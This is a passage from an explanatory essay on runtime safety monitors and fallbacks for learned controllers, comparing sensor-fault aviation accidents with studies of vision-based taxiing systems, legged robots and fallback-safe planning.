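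Hobbs and colleagues looked for hazards by examining the signals between the components and working out when it would be dangerous for a component to send each one wrongly, fail to send it, or send it too early or too late. The most important signal here is the airframe's single report of its own state and the lead aircraft's, which goes to the network, the filter, the envelope monitor, the pilot and the crew. A wrong angle of attack in that report would reach all three automatic components at once.

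The analysis requires the filter to check whether its inputs are reasonable, given their recent history and the aircraft's limits, and to alert the safety pilot to its failure if they are not. This check would have caught the 50-degree spikes on Qantas 72. It would have accepted the readings of about 4 degrees from the frozen vanes on XL Airways 888T, because they were plausible and consistent with their own history.

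The second answer is the pilot, who can compare the instruments with the view out of the window. That view is an independent source, and a good one for the main danger, a collision with the lead aircraft. It is much weaker for the quantities that the envelope monitor checks, since a pilot cannot see an angle of attack of 15 degrees through the canopy. For the envelope monitor, the analysis considers noise and internal faults. It does not list a false state report as a reason the monitor might fail to act, although it relies on the monitor and the pilot together to catch a bad command from the filter.

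Before their detailed analysis, Hobbs and colleagues also listed common causes of trouble, including icing, loss of satellite positioning, loss of sensing, and a pilot who is distracted, overloaded or disoriented. They listed these separately, but on Air France 447 icing caused a loss of sensing and then put the pilot in one of those states, all within a minute. Their list links loss of sensing to collisions, leaving the permitted airspace and failure of the test, but not to loss of control, though a later table lists a wrong state estimate as a possible cause of loss of control.

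The test's rules avoid most of this risk. The aircraft would fly only by day, in clear weather, with no other traffic nearby, and the pilots would end the test if anything unforeseen happened. The analysis assumes that someone in the air or on the ground would notice, which is reasonable for a short test with a pilot who has no other task, but not for an unmanned wingman in cloud. By its own description, the analysis covers only part of what an operational system would need.

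### What the X-62A has flown

The X-62A has since carried many learned controllers, but only the outlines of the safeguards are public. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that software from four companies flew on it over 17 hours in early December 2022 for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2023 the programme's machine-learning flights made the team a finalist for the Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Hatch and Kozaitis's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat on 2 May 2024.

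A separate Lockheed Martin programme trained software to evade missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that test pilots on board can disengage the software. Defence Industry Europe adds that students at the Air Force's test pilot school gave feedback on algorithms that measure how closely the aircraft's real performance matches the simulation. Unlike Sha's monitor, this kind can warn of a novel condition without a computed recovery region, because the simulation no longer predicts what the aircraft does. If it relies on the same sensors as the controller, however, a frozen reading would show up as a mismatch only when the simulation predicts that the reading should change.

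In April 2026 the test pilot school ran two programmes in parallel. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reports that the first, HAVE HEAT, let a learned agent steer the aircraft towards an airborne target using live infrared data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. The second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user, alongside an agent from an outside supplier. These rules sound like the airspace filter in the 2022 analysis, though Kohler does not call them run-time assurance or explain how they work.

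HAVE HEAT is the more relevant of the two. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that such tests usually feed the software simulated sensor data, because real data are noisy, ambiguous and incomplete. A simulated target gives the software a clean track even if the real sensors are performing poorly. The 27 intercepts are evidence that a learned controller can handle the ordinary noise of one real sensor, but they provide little evidence about a sensor that fails. Neither Kohler nor Lockheed Martin says how often a safety pilot or an automatic limit had to intervene.

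An envelope monitor checks limits on the aircraft's own speed, angle of attack and load factor, so a false infrared track of the target could lead the agent to the wrong place without affecting the monitor. However, a collision monitor that used the same infrared track would lose the target when the agent did. The next upgrade adds a radar, which could provide a second track based on a different physical principle.

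### What standards require of the inputs

F3269, a practice for run-time assurance from the standards body ASTM International, describes how civil aviation might accept such a system. Its 2021 edition divides the system much as Sha does, into a complex function that nobody has fully verified, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. It adds an input manager, which handles the data for the trusted parts. Developers have to show that the trusted parts and their data are dependable enough for the hazard involved.

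A verified monitor is of little use if its sensors are unverified, but sensors that are each dependable can still fail together. The three pitot probes on Air France 447 were certified, and they all iced up at the same time. A designer who shows that each sensor rarely fails still has to show that the event that upsets the learned controller does not also upset the monitor's sensors.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions for which they guarantee the learned component's performance, and to monitor during operation whether the inputs stay within those conditions, both in range and in statistical distribution. The system should tell users when the inputs leave these conditions. Applicants should also monitor the outputs.

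An input check of this kind works well when new conditions produce unusual data, such as a speed of 700 knots or a combination of pitch and thrust that never occurred in training. It works poorly when a sensor fails to an ordinary value, as the frozen vanes did at Perpignan. It is more likely to catch such a failure if it considers several inputs together. At Perpignan, the vanes' reading did not fit the aircraft's speed and pitch angle.

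### Wider margins, and errors without a limit

Engineers can protect a recovery region against sensor errors by making it smaller. The 12.6-metre switching distance is the simplest case. The general method is to find every state consistent with the current reading and allow a command only if it would be safe from all of them. For a barrier filter, the condition on h must hold for the worst state in the set.

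If the car's measured speed is 10 m/s and its measured distance is 15 metres, with the same errors as before, the worst case is 11 m/s at 14.5 metres. There h is 2.4 metres, and the filter requires the car to brake at 3.9 m/s² or more, compared with 2.5 m/s² without the allowance for error. At the same measured speed and a measured distance of 12.6 metres, the worst-case h is zero and the filter requires full braking, so the region ends at the same distance for the filter and the switch.

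The cost grows quickly with the size of the error:

| Largest possible speed error | Switching distance at a measured 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 m |
| 1 m/s | 12.6 m |
| 2 m/s | 14.9 m |
| 4 m/s | 20.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 40.5 m |

If the speed sensor's error has no limit, no switching distance is enough. There is usually a physical limit, because a car with a top speed of 30 m/s will never do 50. A monitor could therefore always assume the top speed and switch at about 90 metres. This is safe, but it makes the speed sensor useless and means the learned controller can never drive within 90 metres of a wall. Aircraft have much less room. An A330 in cruise has about 1.5 degrees between its angle of attack and the stall warning, and the frozen vanes at Perpignan were wrong by around 15. A margin of 15 degrees would rule out every angle at which the wing can hold the aircraft up.

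Engineers usually get the limit on the error from tests, which is the weakest part of the method. Ten million readings on dry roads with no error above 1 m/s support a limit of 1 m/s on dry roads, but they give almost no evidence about ice, where the car most needs the margin. A statistical guarantee, such as an error below 1 m/s in 99.99% of readings, has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. If the remaining 0.01% were scattered at random, the next reading would usually correct each large error, but they may all occur together on the same icy bend. The error would then exceed the limit for the whole stop, even though the guarantee holds on average.

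A monitor can sometimes limit an otherwise unlimited error by switching to another source of information. If the speed reading drops from 14 m/s to 10 within a tenth of a second, the monitor can reject it, because the car would have had to slow at 40 m/s², eight times what its brakes can do. It can then estimate the current speed from the last reading it accepted and the accelerations measured since. Researchers who study deliberate attacks on sensors use a similar method, in which the computer stores past states, estimates the present one cautiously and calculates how long it has to bring the system to safety.

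The possible error in such an estimate grows steadily. An accelerometer that is wrong by 0.1 m/s² adds 1 m/s to the possible error in speed every ten seconds. The last trusted reading may already have been wrong by 1 m/s, so after ten seconds the possible error is 2 m/s, and the switching distance at an estimated 10 m/s is 14.9 metres. After 40 seconds the possible error is 5 m/s and the distance is 23 metres. The computer can therefore keep its guarantee for a while if it keeps widening the margin and stops the car before the margin becomes too wide. Pitot probes blocked by ice crystals usually clear within a minute or two, so a temporary guarantee might be enough for the aircraft.

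The scheme works only if the monitor detects the fault. A speed sensor that freezes at 10 m/s while the car speeds up gently to 14 m/s produces no jump, so the last reading the monitor accepted may already be false. The accelerometer would still reveal the change, but only if the monitor compares the two sensors continuously, without waiting for one to look wrong. Faults are harder to detect with a camera, because engineers have no simple physical law that limits how wrong a neural network's reading of an image can be.

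## Learned controllers whose cameras fail: a taxiing aircraft and a walking robot

Engineers train neural networks to extract the few quantities a controller needs from the many thousands of values in a camera image. If an image differs from the training images, the network still outputs numbers, which can be badly wrong without looking unusual.

TaxiNet is a network of this kind that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied it on a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing. From each image the network estimates *p*, the distance from the centreline in metres, and *θ*, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the rate of turn:

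u = tan(−0.74 p − 0.44 θ)

The rule brings the aircraft back to the centreline if both estimates are right, but if the network mistakes another painted line for the centreline, the rule steers the aircraft smoothly onto that line.

### Finding the starts that lead off the runway

Measuring the network's errors is a poor way to find dangerous images. Chakraborty and colleagues found positions where the network's estimates were far off but the aircraft recovered, and others where the estimates were nearly right but small errors added up until the aircraft left the runway. They therefore searched for starting states (a position and a heading) from which the whole system fails within ten seconds.

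For each start, the method calculates V, the smallest margin to the runway edge that the aircraft will have during those ten seconds. Suppose the edge is 10 metres from the centreline and the aircraft starts 4 metres from it. If it swings out to 9 metres before coming back, V is 1 and the start is safe. If it swings out to 11 metres, V is −1 and the start is unsafe. V follows a simple recursion:

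V(state) = min( margin now, V(state a moment later) )

The computer therefore needs TaxiNet's steering command only once for each sampled state, and does not have to simulate every journey to its end. The researchers used a flight simulator to render the camera's view from about a million states, in morning, evening and night light and under clear and overcast skies. They then trained a second neural network to approximate V. The calculation took about 15 hours, while they estimated that simulating a million journeys one by one would have taken about 70 days.

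Some of the failures were unexpected. In the morning, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of one runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night, the marking was too dark to cause this error, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting position. From other starting positions, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because darkness hid the centreline. Cloud made little difference, because TaxiNet averages and shrinks each image before using it.

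Some starts are unsafe whatever the network does, because no steering can keep an aircraft on the runway if it is already at the edge and pointing outwards. To separate these from starts made unsafe by vision errors, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) repeated the calculation for an ideal system without such errors. The vision network added failures mainly near the left and right edges of the runway.

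### Training a detector on the failures

The search is too slow to run while the aircraft is moving, so Chakraborty and colleagues used its results to train a detector. They labelled an image as a failure if the aircraft was in an unsafe state when its camera took the image, and retrained an existing image classifier on 240,000 labelled images from three runways in morning and night light. The detector gives each new image a score between 0 and 1 and raises the alarm if the score is above a threshold.

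They chose the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples kept out of training. If engineers have 1,000 such images, all failures, and want the detector to catch 99.5% of future failures, the method sets the threshold low enough to catch 996 of the 1,000. In the study, the method gave a threshold of 0.019, so the detector raised the alarm unless it rated an image more than 98% likely to be safe.

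The researchers tested the detector in evening light, which it had not trained on. Recall is the share of failure images that it caught, and accuracy is the share of all images that it classified correctly. These are the results under clear skies:

| Runway | In the training data? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson, Alaska | Yes | 99.2% | 98.8% |
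| Newark | No | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9% | 72.3% |

The detector rarely missed a failure, even on new runways, but it misclassified more than a quarter of the images from San Francisco, nearly always as false alarms. The low threshold makes false alarms more common everywhere.

A common alternative is to train several networks and raise an alarm when they disagree. In a test with five copies of TaxiNet, trained from different random starting weights, all five agreed on a wrong answer in some states. Networks that learn from the same images can share a mistake, much as three identical pitot probes can ice up together.

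### Steering by satellite or slowing down

When the detector raises an alarm, one version of the fallback replaces the camera's estimates with a position and heading from satellite navigation, and keeps the same steering rule. The study simulated these readings by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of one unit (a metre for position), to the aircraft's true state, rather than modelling a real receiver. This fallback greatly reduced the set of unsafe starts, which is unsurprising because the simulated readings were always centred on the true values.

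The other version cuts the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for every flagged image. With the detector running, the system processed 25 images a second, compared with 33 for TaxiNet alone. If every image is flagged, the aircraft slows by 0.25 m/s every second, so it would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from its normal 5 m/s. Slowing helps because the rule sets a rate of turn, so a slower aircraft covers less ground while it turns back.

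With this fallback, the share of unsafe starts fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction. For some of the remaining unsafe starts, no steering could have saved the aircraft. The comparison may overstate the fallback's benefit if it used the same ten-second window as the original search, because an aircraft still moving at 2.5 m/s after ten seconds may leave the runway later.

TaxiNet resumes normal control as soon as an image passes the detector. The study's conference version, *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), used the same rule. The reversion is not latched, so one wrongly accepted image can briefly cancel it.

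### Images that look safe

The detector uses only the camera image, so it can recognise a failure only if the image contains something that its training linked to failure. One test runway had yellow lines, which confused TaxiNet. None of the training runways had such lines, and the detector predicted these failures poorly. The conformal guarantee did not help, because it covers only images drawn from the same conditions as the calibration images. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that adding images from the new conditions to the calibration set raises average recall from 99.2% to 99.5%. An airport can add such images before it opens a runway to these aircraft, but it cannot do so for unforeseen conditions.

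A high recall per image is also weak evidence that the detector will work on a single journey, because its misses can cluster, like the car's large speed errors on an icy bend. A yellow line stays in view for many seconds, and the detector may miss it in every image.

A frozen picture would be even harder to detect. Suppose the camera keeps sending its last image, which shows the aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet would command no turn, and the detector would accept the image every time because it is a clear picture of a safe state. If the true heading were 2 degrees off, the aircraft would drift sideways at 0.17 m/s and reach a runway edge 10 metres away in just under a minute. The frozen vanes at Perpignan likewise kept sending the flight control computers a reading that had once been correct. A detector that compared successive images could detect that the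 runway had stopped moving, but this one checks each image separately.

Engineers can also use the failures to improve TaxiNet. Chakraborty and colleagues retrained it on failure images from one runway and reduced the volume of unsafe starting states by 20%. On a different runway, the retrained network did better in some areas and worse in others. It still failed where another runway merged from the right, which the added images didn't show. The detector is still needed to catch the failures that retraining doesn't remove.

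### A robot that learns when to ignore its map

Unlike TaxiNet, a walking robot gets information from contact with the ground. Sensors in its joints and an inertial unit in its body measure how the legs bend and how the body tilts, so the robot soon detects a step that is higher than expected. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) used these measurements to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. Laser scanners or depth cameras also build a map of ground heights, which the controller samples at 208 points around the feet. The map lets the robot lift a leg before it reaches a step, but reflections, snow, tall grass and fog corrupt the map.

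The researchers trained the controller in simulation in two stages. A "teacher" network first learned to walk with perfect knowledge of the terrain, the friction and the forces on the robot. A "student" network then learned to copy the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain, using only the joint and inertial readings and a deliberately corrupted map. Each training run used one of three conditions:

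| Share of runs | Corruption of the map | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Small errors | Normal mapping |
| 30% | Large height errors that differ from foot to foot | Drift in the robot's estimated position, or soft ground |
| 10% | Very large errors at every point | A covered or broken sensor |

The student has to match a teacher that sees the true ground, so relying on a useless map costs it points. A textbook formula gives the ideal compromise. If the map's height errors are typically *m* and those of an estimate from the feet are typically *f*, and the two are independent, the best weight for the map is

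w = f² / (f² + m²)

With foot errors of 5 cm and map errors of 3 cm, the map should have a weight of 0.74. If the map's errors grow to 30 cm, its weight should fall to 0.03. Training rewards the network for behaving close to this formula, though the network does not calculate it. The network contains a gate, a set of factors between 0 and 1 that multiply the features computed from the map. It also has a memory of earlier steps, which lets it detect a bad map when the heights jump or the feet land where the map shows no ground.

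Most of the robot's ability to walk with a bad map seems to come from training on corrupted maps and from the memory, rather than from the gate. When Miki and colleagues removed the gate, the network used good maps less well, but it performed about as well as the original under heavy noise.

### Covered sensors, foam and a mountain path

Miki and colleagues covered the robot's sensors and sent it up and down two steps. The terrain map held no information, so the controller received random heights. The robot bumped into the first step, raised its estimate of the ground's height and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. In another test, the map showed a foam block as solid ground. The robot prepared to step on it, sank in, and lowered its estimate at once. It kept the corrected estimate after lifting the foot.

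The test on a slippery platform is the most relevant to shared causes, because the slipping both called for careful walking and distorted the map, the robot's main source of information about the ground. The robot calculates its position partly from its legs, assuming that a foot on the ground stays still. When the feet slid, that calculation went wrong, and so did the map. The controller detected the low friction from the motion of the legs and body, stepped faster, and relied on the joint and inertial sensors until the map settled. Training had prepared it for this, because the simulator had sometimes made the feet slip.

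Outdoors, the robot completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain loop in Switzerland in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggests, stopping only to have a detached shoe fixed and its batteries changed. Four ANYmals using the same controller covered more than 1,700 metres in an underground robotics competition without a fall. These results are impressive for a robot that often had a wrong map. But even with no falls in 3.9 kilometres, the true rate could be as high as one fall every 1.3 kilometres, at 95% confidence.

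With its map, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while an earlier controller without a map began to fail at 20 cm. It also walked at 1.2 m/s on flat ground, twice the earlier controller's speed. A robot that loses its map therefore performs worse, but it seldom loses its balance on ordinary ground.

### Corruption that nobody simulated

The robot coped with foam blocks and acrylic boxes, though its training simulations included neither. Foam makes the map too high and clear acrylic makes it too low, and both mistakes resemble the height errors in the training runs. The controller therefore seems to need training on the kind of map error, whatever object causes it.

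A cliff is more dangerous than stairs, where a mistaken step causes only a bump. The sensors cannot see the ground beyond the edge, so the map has a gap there, and Miki and colleagues say that the controller treats the surface as continuous and may step off. The joint sensors cannot correct this in time, because they detect the missing ground only when the robot is already moving its weight forward. The researchers suggest that a robot with an explicit estimate of its own uncertainty could probe doubtful ground with a foot first.

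Training also added this noise only to the map, not to the joint and inertial readings, so the student network probably learned to rely on those readings when they disagreed with the map. If a joint sensor reported a false angle, the controller might therefore reject a good map.

### Newer robots

Since then, researchers have trained robots to jump gaps and climb platforms with depth cameras, which makes the loss of vision more serious. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, built a controller for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, that shuts the camera out completely when its images look unreliable. During training, the teacher sometimes had to walk without terrain information, so it learned both to use vision and to do without it. The student predicts the features that the teacher would have drawn from the true terrain and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Its training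 penalises each feature by

½ (e² / s² + ln s²)

where *e* is the error of the prediction and *s²* is the variance that the network claims for it. If the squared error is 4, claiming a variance of 1 costs 2 points, while admitting a variance of 4 costs only about 1.2. The network therefore does best when it is honest about its errors. But the penalty teaches honesty only on images that occur in training, and nothing forces the claimed variance to rise on a new kind of image.

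A separate part of the network turns the uncertainty and the other signals into a reliability score. The camera's features reach the controller only while a gate is open. The gate closes when the score falls below 0.5 and reopens only when it reaches 0.8. If the score runs 0.9, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.82, the gate closes at 0.45 and reopens at 0.82. With a single threshold of 0.5, it would reopen at 0.6. The gate is a compromise between the flight directors on Air France 447, which returned after about a second of agreement, and the Jetstar 787, which stayed in its degraded mode until it landed.

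Wang and colleagues tested three versions in simulation with blocked, patchy or very noisy depth images, on rough ground, slopes and stairs:

| Version | Share of runs completed, by terrain |
|---|---|
| Full system | 95–100% |
| No uncertainty estimate and no gate | 73–96% |
| Teacher never practised without terrain information | 0% |

In the last row, practice without vision made the difference between walking and falling, and the monitor added a smaller improvement. The gate also rejected stripes and reflection-like ellipses, two patterns absent from training. Both visibly damage the image, though, and a clean but outdated picture would be a harder test. The tests also left out gaps and high platforms, because a robot that cannot see them cannot prepare to jump.

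*CAP* (2026) describes a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, that tries to repair damaged depth images. A network with a memory learns to reconstruct a clean depth image from a damaged one, while a second network processes the joint and inertial readings five times as often. The controller always receives the output of both networks. In simulation, the robot reached its goal in 99.6% of runs with clean images and 97.9% with heavily damaged ones, averaged over stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles. The success rate of a comparison system that switched to blind walking when its images looked bad dropped from 93.6% to 20.1%. With heavily damaged images, that system completed 80.6% of the stair runs but none of the others.

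The comparison is not entirely fair, since the switching system had trained only with ordinary sensor noise. Its zero scores are still informative, because a controller that discards a partly usable image cannot cross a gap that the image would have shown. But filling in missing terrain from memory can also introduce errors. When the images hold no information, the network predicts terrain like that in its training, which can be wrong on unfamiliar ground. *CAP* calls this "overshoot". To prepare the controller for it, training sometimes replaced the repaired image's features with noise, zeros, or the features of another simulated robot. Training with another robot's features is the most useful of the three, since they describe plausible terrain that is not there.

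### Planning a way out before the camera fails

A walking robot can usually keep walking when it loses its map, but a delivery drone that loses its vision over a busy road cannot simply land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that avoids situations in which it would have no safe response. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a computer plans several moves ahead, carries out the first, and then plans again.

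At every step, the controller makes a normal plan that uses the camera and a fallback plan that does not. The fallback plan must end in a recovery region where the system can stay safe without the camera. Both plans must begin with the same move, so if the monitor raises the alarm at the next step, the vehicle has already made the first move of a working fallback plan and can carry out the rest.

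A taxiing example shows how this restricts the normal controller. Suppose the aircraft may go no more than 6 metres from the centreline, and that while the camera works its estimates are wrong by at most 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. These are the limits that Sinha and colleagues used. Suppose also, for illustration, that the aircraft moves at 5 m/s and can brake by 1 m/s every second. It needs 12.5 metres to stop, and with a heading error of 7 degrees it drifts 12.5 × sin 7° ≈ 1.5 metres sideways while braking. If the camera shows the aircraft heading straight ahead, the furthest position from which it can still stop safely is

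6 − 1.3 − 1.5 = 3.2 metres

from the centreline. Beyond that, the controller must slow down or steer back, even if the camera is working perfectly. The speed at which it may travel depends on what it could do blind.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road while always keeping a safe place to land within reach. It stayed within reach of the landing area on the near side, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan that reached the other side. A simpler controller that planned its landing only after the camera failed came down on the road. These simulations gave the drone a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning but not the detection of failures.

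Sinha and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect novel conditions for a taxiing aircraft, using the same flight simulator as the TaxiNet study. Their vision network had trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. When rain started 20 seconds into a run, the network's estimates degraded at once, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs shown. The monitor was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error signals a novel condition. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

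The researchers set the alarm threshold from 100 recorded runs in mixed weather. If *k* of those runs contain a camera failure, the chance of missing a new failure is at most

δ + 1/(k + 1) + D

where δ is the risk the designer chooses and D, between 0 and 1, measures how far the new conditions differ from the recorded ones. With δ at 5% and 40 recorded failures, the limit is 7.4% plus D. If the weather is of the recorded kind, D is zero. If it is entirely new, D may be close to 1 and the limit promises nothing. Nobody can calculate D for a condition that nobody has recorded.

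In 900 test runs with the same mix of weather, the monitor stayed within its limit and raised almost no false alarms at a risk of 5%. At a risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would have left it without the fallback. A 10% risk is high for an aircraft, and lowering it requires more recorded failures. Suppose a camera fails once in 10,000 hours and every missed failure ends in catastrophe. To meet the airliner standard of one catastrophe per billion hours, the monitor could then miss no more than one failure in 100,000, and guaranteeing that rate with this method would take about 100,000 recorded failures.

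### What the monitor reads and what the fallback reads

| System | What the monitor reads | What the fallback reads | Return to normal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet with satellite fallback | Camera | Satellite position and heading | At the first image that passes |
| TaxiNet with slowing | Camera | Apparently still the camera, for steering | At the first image that passes |
| ANYmal | Map, joint and inertial sensors | Joint and inertial sensors | Gradual |
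| PROOF | Depth camera, joint and inertial sensors | Joint and inertial sensors | When the score reaches 0.8 |
| Fallback-safe control, taxiing | Camera | Speed from wheel sensors | Never during the run |

In both taxiing systems, the monitor depends on the sensor it is supposed to check, much as the stall warning on Air France 447 depended on the pitot speeds that ice had corrupted. The satellite fallback gives the aircraft a second source for its position, but the system uses it only after the camera's images have raised the alarm. If the system compared the two continuously, it would catch the frozen picture described earlier. With the noise in the study, averaging the satellite position over one second would reduce its error to about 0.2 metres. A disagreement of one metre would then be detectable, and the drifting aircraft would reach it in about six seconds. Real satellite errors change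 slowly, so averaging removes less of them and the threshold would have to be larger, but still much less than 10 metres if the receiver were good enough to steer by.

ANYmal and the Go2 come closer to having an independent check, because rain on a camera lens does not affect their joint sensors. However, those sensors can confirm that a map is wrong only after a foot has touched the ground, whereas a camera-based monitor can raise an alarm before the robot reaches an obstacle. Combining the two, as PROOF does, makes it possible to detect visible damage before contact and hidden errors after it. Neither method covers an image that looks clean but is missing a cliff edge.

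The proof for fallback-safe control explicitly assumes that a "fallback measurement" from the surviving sensors, such as the aircraft's speed, remains accurate at all times, and the simulated wheel sensors always were accurate. Rain may break that assumption, as ice did for the car braking towards a wall. It blurs the camera's view and also lets the braked wheels slip, so the aircraft would need more than the planned distance to stop, and its wheel sensors could read zero while it was still sliding. Designers could plan for wet-runway braking from the start, but the aircraft would then taxi more slowly in dry weather.

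## What the cases share and how far they apply to learned controllers

In nearly every case, an input went wrong, and what happened next depended on a monitor and a fallback. The table also includes an accident not described above, the 2024 crash of a Russian Superjet whose two main angle-of-attack sensors read too high.

| Case | Corrupted input | What the monitor compared | Did it fire? | What the fallback depended on | Latched? | Who took over | Outcome |
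|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Speeds from all three pitot probes | The speeds with each other, and with their value a second earlier | Yes | Pilots reading speeds from the same probes | Yes, except the flight directors | Two copilots | Stall, 228 deaths |
| AirAsia 8501 | None (two computers lost power) | Whether the computers were working | Yes | Pilots with correct speeds | In force to the end | The copilot | Stall, 162 deaths |
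| XL Airways 888T | Two of three vanes | The vanes with each other | Not for the vanes | Pilots trimming by hand | Reversion came after the stall warning | The captain | Stall, 7 deaths |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Two of three vanes | The vanes with each other | Yes, against the good vane | Crew switching off air data units | Forced by the crew | The captain, with advice from the ground | Lost about 4,000 feet, landed safely |
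| Qantas 72 | All data from one air data unit | Each angle with the median | Only for the first spike | The last good value, held for 1.2 seconds | No | The captain | Two pitch-downs, at least 119 injured |
| JetBlue 1230 | Possibly data inside a flight control computer | Not established | Not established | The second computer | Not established | The autopilot, still engaged | Brief pitch-down, 22 minor injuries |
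| 737 MAX (two crashes) | One of two vanes | Nothing | No monitor | Pilots' trim and cutout switches | No reversion | The pilots | 346 deaths |
| Jetstar 787 | Pitot-static pressures | The voted speed with a computed speed and a minimum | Yes | Pilots with a pitch and thrust table | Yes, until landing | The pilots | Landed safely |
| Superjet, 2024 | Two angle-of-attack sensors | Airspeeds with each other | Only an airspeed alert | Pilots acting through the protection | No reversion | The captain | Dive, 3 deaths |
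| TaxiNet (simulated) | Camera image | The image with past failures | Usually | Satellite position, or a lower speed | No | The same steering rule | Fewer runway departures |
| ANYmal | Terrain map | The map with what the feet felt | Gradually | Joint and inertial sensors | No | The same network | Stumbled, kept its balance |
| PROOF (Go2 robot, simulated) | Depth images | Images and body sensors with training experience | Yes | Joint and inertial sensors | Until the score recovered | The same network | Completed 95–100% of runs |
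| Fallback-safe taxiing (simulated) | Camera image in rain | The image with familiar images | Usually | Wheel speed sensors | Yes | Automatic braking | Stopped on the runway in most failures |

### A third crash caused by false angles

On 12 July 2024 the Superjet, a fly-by-wire regional jet, left a maintenance base at Lukhovitsy for Moscow with three crew and no passengers. BAAA's *Crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100-95LR near Apraksino* attributes the false angle-of-attack readings to mechanics mixing up the covers of the left and right sensors. Because they made the same kind of mistake on both sides, the two main air data systems were wrong in the same direction. The crew received an alert that the airspeeds disagreed. According to FlightGlobal, they compared their displays, found 180 and 190 knots, and carried on.

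The threshold for the Superjet's angle-of-attack protection depends on speed and flap setting. As the flaps retracted, the false angle apparently crossed the threshold, and the nose dropped from 5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below it. The first officer pulled his stick fully back, the captain took over, and the aircraft levelled off at 4,500 feet. But it was accelerating, and within 30 seconds it passed its maximum speed of 308 knots. A second protection then raised the nose and extended the spoilers, panels on the wing that slow the aircraft and reduce lift. The aircraft began to sink, with each protection reacting partly to the other's effect. The angle-of-attack protection countered the spoilers' nose-up effect by holding the elevators 6 degrees down for the last 28 seconds of the flight, although the captain's stick was fully back.

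Lufthansa 1829 started from 31,000 feet and lost about 4,000 before its captain levelled off. The Superjet was never much above 5,000 feet. Airbus crews had a procedure for a false activation from December 2014, but BAAA notes that the Superjet's checklist contained none. The Interstate Aviation Committee's *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024), the official investigators' page on the accident, records that the designer has since written one.

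An earlier flight could have served as a warning. On 6 May 2024, mechanics put the sensors from this aircraft on another Superjet, which also showed abnormal angles on take-off. Its crew switched the captain's instruments to the back-up air data computer and landed safely.

### Three ways to fail

In some cases the monitors miss a fault and the protection that pilots expect is absent, most clearly on XL Airways 888T. In others the computers accept false data and act on it, as on Lufthansa 1829, Qantas 72, the two 737 MAX flights and the Superjet. These cases also begin with a missed fault, but the consequences differ. Nothing stopped the XL Airways crew from stalling the aircraft, whereas the Lufthansa aircraft did not follow its crew's commands. On Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501, the computers correctly detected a failure, and the danger came from the fallback to a degraded control law.

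| Failure | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection, protection absent | XL Airways 888T | 7 |
| False action on accepted data | 737 MAX, Superjet, Lufthansa 1829, Qantas 72 | 349 |
| Correct detection, bad fallback | Air France 447, AirAsia 8501, and the Jetstar 787 in a mild form | 390 |

JetBlue 1230 is not included because investigators have not settled what happened. More than half of these deaths followed a correct detection, so a more sensitive monitor would not have prevented them. Because the cases were selected, the proportions are little evidence of how common each failure is. But the cases do show why a detection rate is a poor measure of a whole safety system.

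Availability is a poor measure too. Airbus (2023) notes that normal law's protections remain available after any single failure. On Qantas 72, one unit failed and the protection stayed available, which allowed it to pitch the aircraft down.

The learned systems show the same three failures. The TaxiNet detector missed the failures on the runway with yellow lines. Its false alarms at San Francisco are false actions, though they would only make the aircraft slow down or steer by satellite navigation. The PROOF version whose teacher never practised without terrain information had a bad fallback.

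### When two conditions look the same

A monitor applies a rule to the data it receives, including any past readings it has stored, and either raises an alarm or does not. If a normal condition and a novel one produce exactly the same data, the monitor gives the same result in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the normal condition or misses the novel one.

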